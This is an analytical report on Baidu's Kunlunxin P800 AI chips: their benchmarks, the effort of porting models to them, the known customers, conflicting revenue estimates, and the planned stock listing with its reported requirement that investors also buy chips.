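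The finished models were good, which is some evidence that the chip and its software calculate correctly over a long run. The largest scored 94.75% on a test of reading documents, compared with 95.75% for a Qwen model of similar size. It trailed the Qwen model by more on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, scoring 58% to Qwen's 66%. The developers blame gaps in the training data, and there is no obvious reason to blame the chip.

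None of this evidence includes the number of tokens each card processed per second, which a buyer would need to compare the P800 with Nvidia's or Huawei's chips. The evidence is also more relevant to a company that wants to train models than to ByteDance, which reportedly wanted Iluvatar's chips mostly for inference and probably wanted Kunlunxin's for the same purpose.

### Evidence from inference

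Baidu used an automated research system to make Ernie 5.5 Flash generate text on P800s at about 6.2 times the baseline speed while passing every correctness check, according to a sponsored article on 财新网 that used Baidu's data. This was a low-latency test, where the aim is a quick response rather than the highest total output. Baidu's engineers gave the system a target, a section of code it could change and a set of tests. It then proposed and made changes, ran experiments and recorded what worked.

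The article doesn't give either speed in tokens per second, so the 6.2-fold improvement could be from 5 to 31 or from 50 to 310. The size of the gain suggests that the original software was using the chip poorly. A quick trial of ByteDance's own model on P800s might likewise show only a small part of what the hardware could do.

One of the system's failed experiments replaced a communication method written for this job with a general-purpose one, which slowed the model by 14%. Standard code may run correctly on Kunlunxin's chips and still waste a noticeable share of their speed.

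A test on a Tianchi supernode provides the absolute numbers that the Ernie test lacks. Each card processed 4,100 tokens in prefill and produced 1,006 in decode, presumably per second, with an average of 47.6 milliseconds between one user's tokens, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Tianchi Supernodes Supercharge Large‑Model Inference*. From these it is possible to work out how many people each card served:

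1 ÷ 0.0476 seconds = 21 tokens a second for each user

1,006 ÷ 21 = about 48 users per card

Twenty-one tokens a second is faster than most people read, so it would be acceptable for ordinary chat. It would feel slow in a product that generates long hidden reasoning before it answers, because the user would wait about a minute and a half for 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

These 1,006 tokens aren't directly comparable with the B300's 4,073, because a chip's output depends heavily on the model and the length of the messages, and nothing indicates that the two tests used the same model or message lengths. There seems to be no independent benchmark of a Kunlunxin chip comparable to SemiAnalysis's work.

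Decode in the Tianchi test was 168% faster than on a baseline P800 system, but much of the gain came from software. For example, the engineers cut communication from 40% to 15% of each layer's time, which alone would make a layer about 1.4 times as fast if the calculations took as long as before. In another of Baidu's comparisons, a supernode outperformed a single eight-card machine by just over 16% for prefill and 17% for decode. This may be closer to what the extra links contribute when the software on both sides is equally good.

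Storing parameters in fewer bits also makes a model faster. Baidu found that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced about 1.5 times as many tokens at 8 bits per parameter as at 16, according to BestHub's *How Baidu’s End‑to‑End Quantization Stack Supercharges Large‑Model Inference on Kunlun XPU*. Halving the bytes would have doubled the speed if reading parameters were the only limit. Some of the time presumably went on conversation notes, communication and other work that 8-bit parameters speed up less.

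Some of Baidu's claims are too vague to use. In November 2026 it said that its Ernie search model runs on a single machine with eight Kunlun cards and delivers a 50% higher return on investment there than on similar chips. A 财闻 article carried by 东方财富网 points out that Baidu did not say how it calculated the return, which chips it compared or how it ran the test. BestHub's *Accelerate LLM Deployment on Baidu Kunlun XPU with the Open‑Source vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin* states that the P800's throughput and latency match those of leading AI accelerators, but this claim is also too vague to use.

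P800s appear able to run a chatbot like Doubao at a comfortable speed for users, but it is unclear how much this would cost. If a P800 did 80% of the work of an H20 (an invented figure), ByteDance would need five P800s to replace four H20s, plus the extra servers, electricity and space. Whether that is a good deal depends on the price of the cards and on which other chips ByteDance can get.

### Moving a model from Nvidia's software to Kunlunxin's

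ByteDance would also have to make its software run on the new chips. Most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, but rarely write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls small programs, known as operators or kernels, to carry out each step on the chip. Specialists have spent years tuning these operators for Nvidia hardware.

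Baidu says Kunlun chips are cheaper to develop for because they are compatible with Nvidia's software, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Unveils Ambitious AI Chip Roadmap Targeting 1 Million Card Cluster* (2025). Such compatibility generally lets developers keep most of their model code and familiar commands, but programmers still have to write the underlying operators for the chip's particular units. A Kunlun chip handles matrix multiplication in one type of unit, simple element-by-element arithmetic in another and functions such as logarithms in a third, according to BestHub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Unlocks Peak LLM Performance on Kunlun XPU*.

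For inference, Baidu's open-source plug-in vLLM-Kunlun connects Kunlun chips to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The plug-in supports more than 20 models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and customers need to do little extra work to run one of them. To add a new model, developers should start with an assessment and then write the files that describe the model to the plug-in, according to the vLLM-Kunlun manual. If the model uses an operation that the chip's software lacks, someone also has to write an operator for it.

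Engineers from Baidu and Kunlunxin took two days to go through this process with MiMo Flash V2, a 309-billion-parameter model from the phone maker Xiaomi, according to Baidu Geek Talk's *How Baidu’s vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin Powered MiMo Flash V2 on Kunlun XPU*. The standard version of vLLM could not handle the model's unusual attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, so the engineers extended an existing Kunlun operator to add the missing function. They then used one tool to compare each layer's output with that of the same layer on a GPU, and another to find the slow steps. They reported no loss of accuracy.

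Two days is impressive, but the people doing the work knew the chip well and already had an operator close to the one they needed. The model also has to run fast, as well as accurately. When engineers moved Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to Kunlun chips, the main bottleneck was an ordinary line of code that cleared part of the memory. Replacing it with operators made for Kunlun chips cut the wait for the first token by more than 20% on 4,000-token messages, according to BestHub's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Brings CUDA‑Like Inference to Kunlun XPU*. The original line was valid and produced the right result, so engineers could not have told from software compatibility alone that it would be slow on this hardware.

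The article reports a 99.57% match with a GPU for individual steps. Small numerical differences between two kinds of chip are normal and usually harmless. But for a product as large as Doubao, ByteDance would want to check that these differences did not change answers in ways users would notice, for instance in long calculations or rare languages.

In a text reposted on AMEYA360's *昆仑芯P800×DeepSeekV3/R1,国产AI芯片首发*, Kunlunxin says that its software is highly compatible with mainstream AI tools and lowers the cost of moving a model. But in the same text, its head of software credits the fast launch of GLM-5 on Kunlun chips to rebuilding low-level operators, work that customers largely avoid when Kunlunxin does it for them.

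That arrangement is easy for open models, which Kunlunxin's engineers can download. But Doubao runs on ByteDance's own models, so ByteDance would have to either do the tuning itself, with engineers who are new to the chip, or show a Baidu subsidiary how its models work. It could reveal less by asking Kunlunxin to tune individual operators rather than a whole model, but even a list of the operators and their sizes would reveal something about the design.

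Engineers would also have to repeat the tuning and testing after every major change to the model. ByteDance already has to support Nvidia's, Huawei's and Cambricon's chips as well as its own, and Kunlunxin's would add another version. For a few hundred cards, the work would hardly be worthwhile. With tens of thousands, a 20% improvement from replacing one operator would save thousands of cards, and ByteDance could easily justify a permanent team.

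## How did Baidu come to sell its chips to other companies?

Baidu began designing AI chips to save money on its own computing, and it was still Kunlunxin's main customer in 2024. Kunlunxin's sales to other companies have grown since then, helped by one very large order from the state-owned phone company China Mobile. Kunlunxin has not published its accounts, so its sales figures come from press reports, materials for investors and analysts' forecasts.

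### From internal project to separate company

Baidu set up an AI computing team in 2011, according to 伯虎财经. Reuters says Kunlunxin began as a unit inside Baidu in 2012, which fits if the team came first. Robin Li said Baidu started this work because other companies' chips cost too much. Baidu was mainly a search company at the time, so most of the computing it hoped to make cheaper was presumably for search.

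At the prices Li has quoted, Baidu saves about 48,000 yuan with each of its own chips that it uses. If the design work cost 1 billion yuan (an invented figure), Baidu would need to use about 21,000 chips to recover that cost, and each new generation would add a new design cost. Selling chips to other companies is a way to recover these costs sooner.

Baidu showed its first Kunlun chip in 2018 and began using it on a large scale in its own business in 2020. 伯虎财经 says Baidu had a head start of at least five years over other Chinese internet companies. But Baidu took seven years to develop that first chip, and Huawei also announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. By 2025 Huawei was shipping seven times as many cards as Kunlunxin.

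In 2021 Baidu turned its chip department, the Intelligent Chip and Architecture Division, into a separate company called Kunlunxin. Outside investors first put money into it that April, at a valuation of about $1.86 billion, according to Pandaily's *Baidu Plans Spin-Off of Kunlunxin Chip Unit for Independent Hong Kong Listing* (2026). Having outside investors gave Kunlunxin a stronger reason to look for other customers. An internal department needs to save its owner money, but outside shareholders gain only if the company itself becomes more valuable. That is hard when the only large customer also controls the company and can influence its prices.

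Outside sales began to grow more than two years after the split. Reuters reported in December 2025 that they had grown gradually over the previous two years, according to The Standard's *Baidus Kunlunxin valued at close to 23 billion eyes Hong Kong IPO*. In 2023, Baidu itself ordered AI chips worth about 450 million yuan ($62 million) from Huawei, a competitor in cloud computing, because it expected new US sanctions to restrict its supply from Nvidia, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu ‘Turns To Huawei’ For AI Chips*. By 2026, there was therefore already a precedent for a Chinese internet company buying chips from a rival.

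The P800 entered mass production in 2024. Baidu has since begun training models on its own chips in place of some of Nvidia's, according to four people cited in Qianer Liu's article *Alibaba and Baidu Adopt Their Own AI Chips* in the technology publication The Information. The timing suggests that the P800 made outside sales easier, because Kunlunxin could now offer a chip that Baidu trusted to train its own models. However, US restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China in these years would also have helped any Chinese supplier with a usable product.

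### The outside customers

Kunlunxin has more than 100 business customers, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), but press reports name only a few of them.

China Mobile is the best-documented outside customer. In a 2025 tender, it ordered more than 1 billion yuan (about $143 million) of Kunlunxin's products. Several outlets have reported the order, and large tenders by state-owned companies usually leave a public record, so a false claim would be easy to catch. China Mobile's cloud business competes with Baidu's, so the order is a partial precedent for a sale to ByteDance, although Baidu competes with China Mobile for consumers much less than it does with ByteDance.

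伯虎财经 also lists China Merchants Bank, the metals research group 中国钢研, and State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, as P800 customers, but does not give the size of their orders. They fit the industries where Baidu says Kunlunxin has delivered P800 clusters, which 刘 reports are internet services, finance, energy and manufacturing.

According to the same commentary, Baidu's ownership makes Kunlunxin's chips harder to sell to government bodies and state-owned companies. They do not want to depend on a single internet company, so they may find an independent supplier like Cambricon easier to accept. Kunlunxin's customer list suggests this problem is not decisive, but we don't know how many tenders it has lost as a result.

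Tencent would be a much closer precedent for ByteDance because it is also a large private internet company that competes with Baidu in AI models and the cloud. But the evidence is much weaker, since the June Reuters story relied on one unnamed source for the claim that Tencent was already a customer.

伯虎财经 makes the stronger claim that Tencent has become an important customer, and attributes it to The Information. If the attribution is right, a second news organisation has reported the relationship. But 伯虎财经 may have mixed up two stories. The Information's late June article, Qianer Liu's *Baidu's Chip Unit Asked IPO Investors to Buy Its Semiconductors*, was about Kunlunxin's plans to list its shares. DoNews' one-line summary puts the listing news next to the claims that Tencent was a customer and that ByteDance might become one, both of which Reuters had reported two weeks earlier.

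The transcript of Baidu's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) contains one more hint about Tencent, though it is weak evidence at best. Robin Li listed Tencent's Hunyuan 3 among the models that Kunlunxin's chips had recently begun to support. Tencent would need this support to run Hunyuan on Kunlunxin's cards. But Li also named models from three other Chinese developers, and Kunlunxin can adapt an openly released model without its developer buying anything.

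钛媒体's *不缺客户的昆仑芯，为什么上市前要求投资者“捆绑式”采购芯片？* (29 June 2026) goes further than Reuters, stating that Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer Pinduoduo have all bought Kunlunxin's products. It gives no source, date or quantity for these purchases. The ByteDance claim also conflicts with the denial of any purchasing arrangement that 南方都市报 reported in November. The article probably turned "considering" into "bought", although ByteDance could have made a small purchase that nobody else reported.

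The well-documented customers are therefore mostly state-owned. The claims that companies most similar to ByteDance are customers come from unnamed sources or have no source at all.

Baidu has also disclosed that Kunlunxin has delivered several P800 clusters of around 10,000 cards each since the start of 2025. It did not name the buyers, and some of the clusters may be Baidu's own. Three such clusters would equal a quarter of Kunlunxin's 2025 shipments, so a few large buyers probably take much of what it makes.

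### Buying a chip and renting one

Kunlunxin exhibited chips, complete computing systems and software at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, according to Sina's *全系列AI算力产品集中展示，昆仑芯科技亮相WAIC2026* (2026). The smallest useful purchase is a card, but a customer can also buy an eight-card server, a supernode, or a whole cluster, including the network that connects its machines. A bank that wants a working system might prefer one of the larger packages, but ByteDance designs and runs its own data centres, so it could probably manage with cards or servers.

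In each case the customer owns the equipment. The supplier records the income once the customer accepts the delivery, and the customer spreads the cost over the years it uses the chips, as 象先志's *英伟达“跌倒”，会是平头哥和昆仑芯的窗口期吗？* (2026) explains. Kunlunxin's income in a given year therefore depends on how much its customers invest that year. Even a satisfied customer may not order more cards for some time.

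In Baidu's GPU cloud, customers only rent the chips and Baidu keeps the hardware. Suppose a card sells for 30,000 yuan or rents for 1,000 yuan a month (the rent is invented). For 1,000 cards:

Sale: 1,000 × 30,000 yuan = 30 million yuan, once

Rental: 1,000 × 1,000 yuan × 12 months = 12 million yuan a year

The total rent exceeds the sale price after two and a half years, but Baidu has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff out of it. Baidu also bears the risk that the customer leaves or that the chips become outdated. Long contracts reduce this risk, and Baidu has been getting more of them. Its three largest GPU cloud customers by contract value all signed multi-year renewals in 2026, one for six times as long as before, according to 财新网.

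The difference also affects who counts as an outside customer. If a games company rents P800s from Baidu's cloud, Baidu receives money from outside the group, but Kunlunxin's customer for the cards is Baidu. The games, e-commerce and lifestyle companies that Li mentioned on the August call were cloud customers, and there is no sign that any of them has bought a chip.

Growth in Baidu's GPU cloud is a poor measure of Kunlunxin's outside sales. GPU cloud revenue rose 43% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to 第一财经, but Baidu does not appear to publish what share of that computing runs on Kunlunxin's chips rather than Nvidia's.

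### Conflicting revenue figures

The best-sourced revenue figures come from Reuters, which reported them in December 2025 after seeing materials prepared for investors in Kunlunxin. DoNews published lower figures that month, and Wallstreetcn's *Kunlun Xin is sprinting for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gave a higher one in January. The banks Nomura and JPMorgan have made forecasts for 2026.

| Year | Revenue | Where it appears | Status |
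|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 billion yuan, with a net loss of about 200 million | The Standard (Reuters) | Reported result |
| 2024 | Over 1 billion yuan | DoNews | Reported result |
| 2024 | Over $140 million, or about 1 billion yuan | Pandaily | Reported result |
| 2025 | Over 2 billion yuan | DoNews | Reported before the year ended |
| 2025 | Over 3.5 billion yuan, breaking even | The Standard (Reuters) | Kunlunxin's forecast |
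| 2025 | About 5 billion yuan | Wallstreetcn | Forecast |
| 2026 | 6.6 billion yuan | 钛媒体 | Nomura's forecast |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion yuan | 伯虎财经 | JPMorgan's forecast |

There is still no final figure for 2025. In mid-November 2026, 象先志 used the numbers from the December 2025 Reuters story, which suggests that no better numbers were public.

The more likely figure for Kunlunxin's 2024 revenue is 2 billion yuan. Pandaily, which gives one of the lower figures, also states that Kunlunxin's revenue was higher than that of Cambricon, a listed company that reported about 1.17 billion yuan for that year. Kunlunxin could have exceeded that with only a little over 1 billion, but 2 billion fits the comparison better. "Over 1 billion" may have been a cautious description of a larger number.

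The 2025 figures are further apart, but the number of cards Kunlunxin shipped offers a rough check. IDC put it at about 116,000:

2 billion yuan ÷ 116,000 = about 17,000 yuan per card

3.5 billion yuan ÷ 116,000 = about 30,000 yuan per card

5 billion yuan ÷ 116,000 = about 43,000 yuan per card

The lowest of these is less than the 20,000 yuan that Li said it cost Baidu to make a chip. His figure may refer to an older and cheaper chip, and Kunlunxin may charge Baidu very little. But revenue also includes servers and software, which should raise the average, so revenue barely above 2 billion yuan looks too low. We can't determine from this check whether 3.5 billion or 5 billion is closer, but the 3.5 billion figure came from the company's own materials.

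Alternatively, the lower figures may leave out sales to Baidu. For 2025, they are a little over half of the Reuters figures, which would fit the report that outside customers would provide more than half of that year's revenue. This explanation fits 2024 less well, because it would mean that outside customers already provided about half of revenue when, by most accounts, Kunlunxin was selling mainly to Baidu.

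JPMorgan's forecast has a similar problem. Chang and Li reported in DIGITIMES in December 2025 that the bank expected Baidu's chip sales to rise sixfold to about $1.1 billion in 2026. That implies 2025 sales of about $183 million, or 1.3 billion yuan, which is lower than any figure in the table for that year but close to 40% of 3.5 billion yuan. JPMorgan may therefore have been counting only sales outside Baidu. If so, 伯虎财经 is wrong to present the forecast as Kunlunxin's total revenue, and the forecast is not comparable with Nomura's.

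Nomura raised its forecast from 5.4 billion yuan to 6.6 billion because it expected more demand for inference chips. The new figure would be 89% more than Kunlunxin expected for 2025, which is less than a sixfold increase.

### The share that comes from outside Baidu

Press reports give two figures for outside customers' share of Kunlunxin's business, about 40% and over half. Sun (2025) includes both. The higher figure is a forecast for 2025 from people who spoke to Reuters. The 40% figure usually appears without a year, as in Pandaily's report.

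Later writers have dropped the word "expected". 钛媒体 says the outside share passed 50% in 2025, citing public information that appears to be the forecast. In December 2025, Reuters reported that most of Kunlunxin's revenue for the year would come from outside Baidu, but in January 2026 a Reuters story carried by The Standard described Kunlunxin as mainly supplying Baidu, probably because nobody had updated an old background paragraph.

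The simplest way to reconcile the two figures is to assume that 40% refers to 2024 or early 2025, and that the share then rose. Using Reuters' revenue figures:

2024: 40% of 2 billion yuan = 800 million yuan from outside

2025: 50% of 3.5 billion yuan = 1.75 billion yuan from outside

The increase is 950 million yuan, slightly less than China Mobile's order. If Kunlunxin delivered that whole order in 2025, this one customer could account for all the growth in outside sales. Without it, outside customers would have provided only 30% of revenue, a smaller share than the year before. (Some of the deliveries may have fallen in 2026, in which case other customers must have bought more.)

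If the 40% refers to 2025 instead, outside sales were 1.4 billion yuan and China Mobile could have provided more than 70% of them. One combination of the published figures, revenue of 2 billion yuan and an outside share of 40%, can be ruled out because it would put outside sales at 800 million yuan, less than China Mobile's order alone.

This suggests that Kunlunxin had one very large outside customer in 2025 and many small ones. If about 100 small customers spent 750 million yuan between them, they averaged 7.5 million yuan each, or around 250 cards at 30,000 yuan per card. At the same price, a ByteDance order for 50,000 cards would bring in 1.5 billion yuan, almost as much as all the outside sales expected for 2025. The 50,000 figure is the size of the reported Iluvatar order, and no source gives it for Kunlunxin.

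### Dou Shen's case for Kunlunxin

Dou Shen, who runs Baidu's cloud business, made the company's fullest recent argument for Kunlunxin on the results call of 18 August 2026. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked what would drive Kunlunxin's growth and what role it would play within Baidu. Dou replied that Baidu was "very confident" in Kunlunxin's long-term prospects, but did not name a customer or give a figure for chip sales.

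Dou began with demand, which he, like Li, expects to grow for inference in particular as people use AI agents for more tasks. Kunlunxin's own orders lend this some support. An unnamed person in the Chinese chip industry told 钛媒体 that the company had more than 320,000 cards on order, enough to fill its schedule until the end of 2026.

That number needs some caution. It is almost three times what Kunlunxin shipped in 2025, and at 30,000 yuan a card the orders would be worth 9.6 billion yuan, more than either bank's revenue forecast for 2026. Some of the orders may be from Baidu, and in a shortage customers often order from several suppliers and later cancel what they do not need. Other buyers may want Kunlunxin's shares as much as its chips. The company reportedly asked investors in its planned listing to buy chips worth three to seven times their share subscription, according to The Straits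 Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

Dou also expected chip supply in China to remain tight for some time. He argued that customers want reliable, cost-efficient domestic chips, and that this favours companies able to deliver them in large numbers. The China Mobile order and the 10,000-card clusters are good evidence that Kunlunxin can win large orders and deliver at least some of them. But the shortage makes it harder to tell how much customers like the product, because a company that cannot get the chips it wants will buy the ones it can get.

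Repeat orders would be better evidence, because a customer that buys again has already tried the chips in its own data centre. No public report appears to describe a second order from any of Kunlunxin's named customers. Baidu gave details of renewals in its GPU cloud, so its silence about repeat chip orders could mean there have been none. But companies preparing to list their shares usually have to be careful about what they disclose, and most of the known customers are recent, so it may be too early for them to have reordered.

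Dou's last argument was that Kunlunxin belongs to a larger system. Baidu makes its own chips, runs its own cloud and develops its own models and applications, so its engineers can adjust each part to suit the others. This is a good reason for Baidu to own a chip company, and the integration may appeal to a bank or manufacturer that wants a complete system from one supplier. It matters much less to ByteDance, which has its own cloud and models and would have to make Kunlunxin's chips work with those.

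## How is Kunlunxin's planned stock market listing tied to chip sales?

Kunlunxin reportedly asked investors who wanted shares in its stock market listing to spend three to seven times as much on its chips. The Information reported this on 28 June 2026, thirteen days after the Reuters story about ByteDance. If the report is right, some of Kunlunxin's orders may come from companies that want its shares more than its chips. Baidu has not confirmed the arrangement, and the listing has not yet taken place.

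### The steps so far

In early December 2025, Baidu's plans for a listing were still at an early stage, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Baidu Is Said to Weigh Hong Kong IPO for AI Chip Unit* (2025). Kunlunxin filed a confidential application with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 1 January 2026, and Baidu announced the filing the next day.

When a company applies confidentially, the exchange examines its draft prospectus in private, and the company does not have to publish the draft until after passing a hearing at the exchange. This is why Kunlunxin's accounts are still not public almost a year after it applied.

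Baidu's January announcement said the spin-off would let investors value Kunlunxin separately from Baidu and invest in AI chips alone. It also said Kunlunxin would be able to raise its own money, and that a listing would raise its profile among customers and suppliers. The mention of customers suggests that Baidu saw the listing partly as a way to sell more chips.

A listing could also let Kunlunxin pay for new chips with money from outside investors instead of Baidu. Baidu invested 7.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and had negative free cash flow of 4.7 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026).

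On 7 May 2026 Kunlunxin also began preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's section for technology companies. China International Capital Corporation is advising it, and the Hong Kong plan remains in place, according to City News Service's *Chinese AI and Robotics Firms Accelerate IPO Plans*. During this preparation, which Chinese regulators call tutoring, a securities firm trains the company's directors and main shareholders in their legal duties and checks that its accounts and controls are in order before the company applies to list.

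The headline of TechNode's August article *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) mentions a Hong Kong listing by the end of the year. This probably refers to Baidu's own shares, which gained a second primary listing in Hong Kong around the start of September. 刘 reported that on Baidu's 18 August results call, executives said only that Kunlunxin's listing was still moving forward.

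In the latest news, from 3 November, Baidu told 第一财经 that rumours of a delay were untrue. It said that Kunlunxin was still at the confidential filing stage and that regulations prevented it from disclosing any progress. Baidu had never published a listing date, so it is unclear what a delay would have meant. The Standard reported that investment materials Reuters saw in 2025 gave early 2027 as the target for completing the listing. Kunlunxin could still meet that target. No report since 3 November appears to show that it has passed its listing hearing.

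### Baidu's stake

Baidu owned 57.67% of Kunlunxin when the chip company began preparing to list in Shanghai, while earlier press reports put the stake at about 59%. The difference may come from new shares issued to other investors or employees.

Baidu expects Kunlunxin to remain its subsidiary, which means that Baidu would still control it and include its sales in the group's accounts. How far the listing reduces Baidu's stake depends on how many new shares Kunlunxin sells. If these made up 13% of the enlarged company, Baidu would be left with almost exactly half:

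57.67% × 0.87 = 50.2%

Listing in both Hong Kong and Shanghai could exceed that. Baidu could probably still control Kunlunxin with slightly less than half the shares, because the rest would be spread among many owners, but it might need voting agreements with some of them.

### From $3 billion to $50 billion

Kunlunxin's last private fundraising, in the second half of 2025, valued it at 21 billion yuan ($3 billion), according to Reuters' *Baidu's AI Chip Arm Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The Information's two sources said it was aiming for $50 billion. The Next Web's *Baidu’s chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gives two figures from the weeks in between, and DoNews gives a third.

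| When | Valuation | Where it appeared | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | At least $3 billion | Bloomberg | Current value, from unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | 21 billion yuan ($3 billion) | Reuters | Price in the last private fundraising |
| May 2026 | HK$50 billion ($6.4 billion) | DoNews | Possible value |
| May 2026 | HK$100 billion ($12.8 billion) | TrendForce, cited by The Next Web | Press figure |
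| June 2026 | $14.7 billion | South China Morning Post, cited by The Next Web | Reported target |
| June 2026 | $50 billion | The Information, cited by The Next Web | Reported target |

It is more likely that the target rose, or that people involved in the listing had different targets, than that somebody confused Hong Kong and US dollars. The number 50 billion does appear in both currencies, but The Information had two sources, and by June other publications had already reported much more than HK$50 billion.

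The $3 billion valuation of Kunlunxin was probably out of date early on. Bloomberg reported that the company had hired banks for a $2 billion listing, according to TheStreet. At a $3 billion valuation, Kunlunxin would have to sell about two-thirds of itself to raise that much, and Baidu would lose control. At $14.7 billion, it would need to sell about 14%.

A price of $50 billion is 338 billion yuan at June's rate of 6.76 yuan to the dollar, or about 51 times Nomura's forecast of Kunlunxin's 2026 revenue. A buyer at that price would be assuming many years of very fast growth.

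Baidu's own shares suggest that investors did not believe in such a price, at least by November. At the start of January, Baidu's market value was HK$391.1 billion at HK$142.20 a share, according to Caixin Global. On 17 November the shares closed at HK$70.90, a five-year low. If the number of shares had not changed much, the whole company was worth:

HK$391.1 billion × 70.90 ÷ 142.20 = HK$195 billion, or about $25 billion

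Baidu's stake in a $50 billion Kunlunxin would be worth almost $29 billion. Investors would therefore have been valuing the rest of Baidu, including its search engine and cloud business, at less than zero. Parent companies often trade for less than the sum of their parts because shareholders cannot be sure of receiving the value of a subsidiary. Even so, a gap this large suggests that few shareholders expected Kunlunxin to be worth $50 billion.

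### How the chip purchases would work

An investor's subscription is the amount it would spend on shares in the offering. At the reported ratio of three to seven times, an investor subscribing $100 million would have to order:

$100 million × 3 = $300 million of chips

$100 million × 7 = $700 million of chips

The investor would spend $400 million to $800 million in total, mostly on hardware. Kunlunxin's own revenue forecast implies a rough average price of about 30,000 yuan a card in 2025. At that price, the order would be for 68,000 to 158,000 cards. Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 in all of 2025.

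It is unclear how firm the request was. *Baidu subsidiary Kunlunxin seeks US$50B IPO valuation* (Hess, 2026) describes the purchases as a condition of taking part, while The Next Web writes that Kunlunxin "asked" for them. Reuters could not immediately verify any of it, and Baidu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times.

Kunlunxin is very unlikely to have made the same demand of every investor. If it raised $2 billion and required chip orders for every dollar, investors would have to buy $6 billion to $14 billion of chips, or 1.4 million to 3.2 million cards. All Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025. Ordinary fund managers also have no data centres for the cards.

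The request makes more sense for a few large companies that use chips themselves. In Hong Kong offerings, such companies can become cornerstone investors, which promise in advance to buy a fixed amount of shares and are guaranteed to receive them. The exchange generally does not let a company give these investors other benefits, so Kunlunxin would have difficulty offering them cheap chips.

### Real customers

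The condition costs little for an investor that needs AI chips anyway. Suppose a cloud company already plans to spend $300 million on domestic chips and could choose between Kunlunxin and a similar supplier. If it buys the chips from Kunlunxin, buys $100 million of shares in the listing, and the shares then rise by 30%, its $30 million gain works like a 10% discount on the chips. The discount comes at the expense of Kunlunxin's existing shareholders, who sold the shares too cheaply.

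A customer that owns shares in Kunlunxin could well stay, because switching suppliers is expensive and because it would gain from the company's success. For a chip designer that needs large buyers to test and recommend its products, keeping such a customer may be worth more than the money from the offering.

China Mobile buys Kunlunxin's chips, and one of its funds has invested in the company. The fund took part in Kunlunxin's 2025 fundraising, which brought in more than 2 billion yuan, and China Mobile placed its large chip order in August of that year. No source states that the investment and the order depended on each other. But because Kunlunxin's best-documented outside order came from a group with a financial interest in the company, the order is slightly weaker evidence that the chips were chosen on merit.

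### Why tied orders make demand harder to read

An investor might also buy chips it hardly needs. If it spends $300 million on cards and can resell them only at a 10% loss, it loses $30 million, which a 30% rise in its $100 million of shares would cover. With $700 million of cards, the shares would have to rise by 70%. That may have seemed a reasonable bet, because shares in Moore Threads, another Chinese chip designer, started trading in December 2025 at more than five times their offer price.

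Kunlunxin would record a normal sale in either case. The difference would show only later, when the cloud company ordered more cards and the other investor did not. Resold cards would also compete with Kunlunxin's new ones.

The orders could also help justify the valuation. More orders lead analysts to forecast higher revenue, which supports a higher share price and so rewards the investors who placed the orders. Each step is reasonable if the demand is real, but if it isn't, the forecasts will be too high once the incentive to order has gone.

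On the same weekend as The Information's report, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, warned about deals in which chipmakers take stakes in AI developers that then commit to buying the chipmakers' products. It called the terms "typically poorly disclosed". The Next Web, not the bank, drew the comparison with Kunlunxin.

The comparison is only partly fair. In the arrangements the bank described, money that a chipmaker invests can come back to it as revenue. Kunlunxin's investors would pay it for both the shares and the chips, so it would not be financing its own sales. But in both cases, outsiders cannot tell from the sales figures how much customers would have bought without the financial link. Kunlunxin has also not published its prospectus or the terms of any tied order.

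Kunlunxin reportedly had 320,000 cards on order in June, which would be worth about $1.4 billion at 30,000 yuan each. Investors subscribing for a total of $200 million to $470 million of shares could account for all of those orders, depending on the ratio of chip orders to money invested. There is no evidence that they do. Still, a company with a full schedule would not obviously need to press investors for orders, unless it was trying to fill its 2027 schedule or was already counting on the investors' orders.

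### Is ByteDance involved in the offering?

No source appears to name ByteDance as an investor or to link its interest in the chips to the offering. The Thai news site RYT9 summarized The Information's report the next day. The summary mentions ByteDance only as a company considering Kunlunxin's chips, and lists Tencent as an existing customer.

The Reuters sources did not mention Kunlunxin offering ByteDance shares along with chips. It could have done so, since the two stories came close together, but ByteDance had a good reason to consider the chips alone, because it was also talking to Iluvatar.

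Buying shares alongside chips would give ByteDance far too small a stake in Kunlunxin to influence which customers get chips first. An order for 50,000 cards, the size reported for Iluvatar, would cost ByteDance about $220 million. At the reported ratios of share subscriptions to chip orders, it would also buy $32 million to $74 million of shares, or at most 0.15% of Kunlunxin at a $50 billion valuation.

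### Would a listing make a rival more willing to buy?

If Kunlunxin lists in Hong Kong, ByteDance could see roughly how much Kunlunxin sells to Baidu, its controlling shareholder, and on what terms. Companies listed there have to disclose significant deals with a controlling shareholder, and the other shareholders vote on the largest ones.

The prospectus would also show how much Kunlunxin depends on a few buyers. Denglin, a smaller Chinese GPU designer, passed its Hong Kong listing hearing on 25 October 2026. Its top five customers provided 90.4% of its revenue in the first four months of the year, according to 财经网.

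ByteDance may not welcome all of this disclosure. Prospectuses often replace the names of other companies with letters, but the article about Denglin includes guesses at the identities of two Denglin competitors listed that way. Reporters could probably identify a customer as large as ByteDance just as easily.

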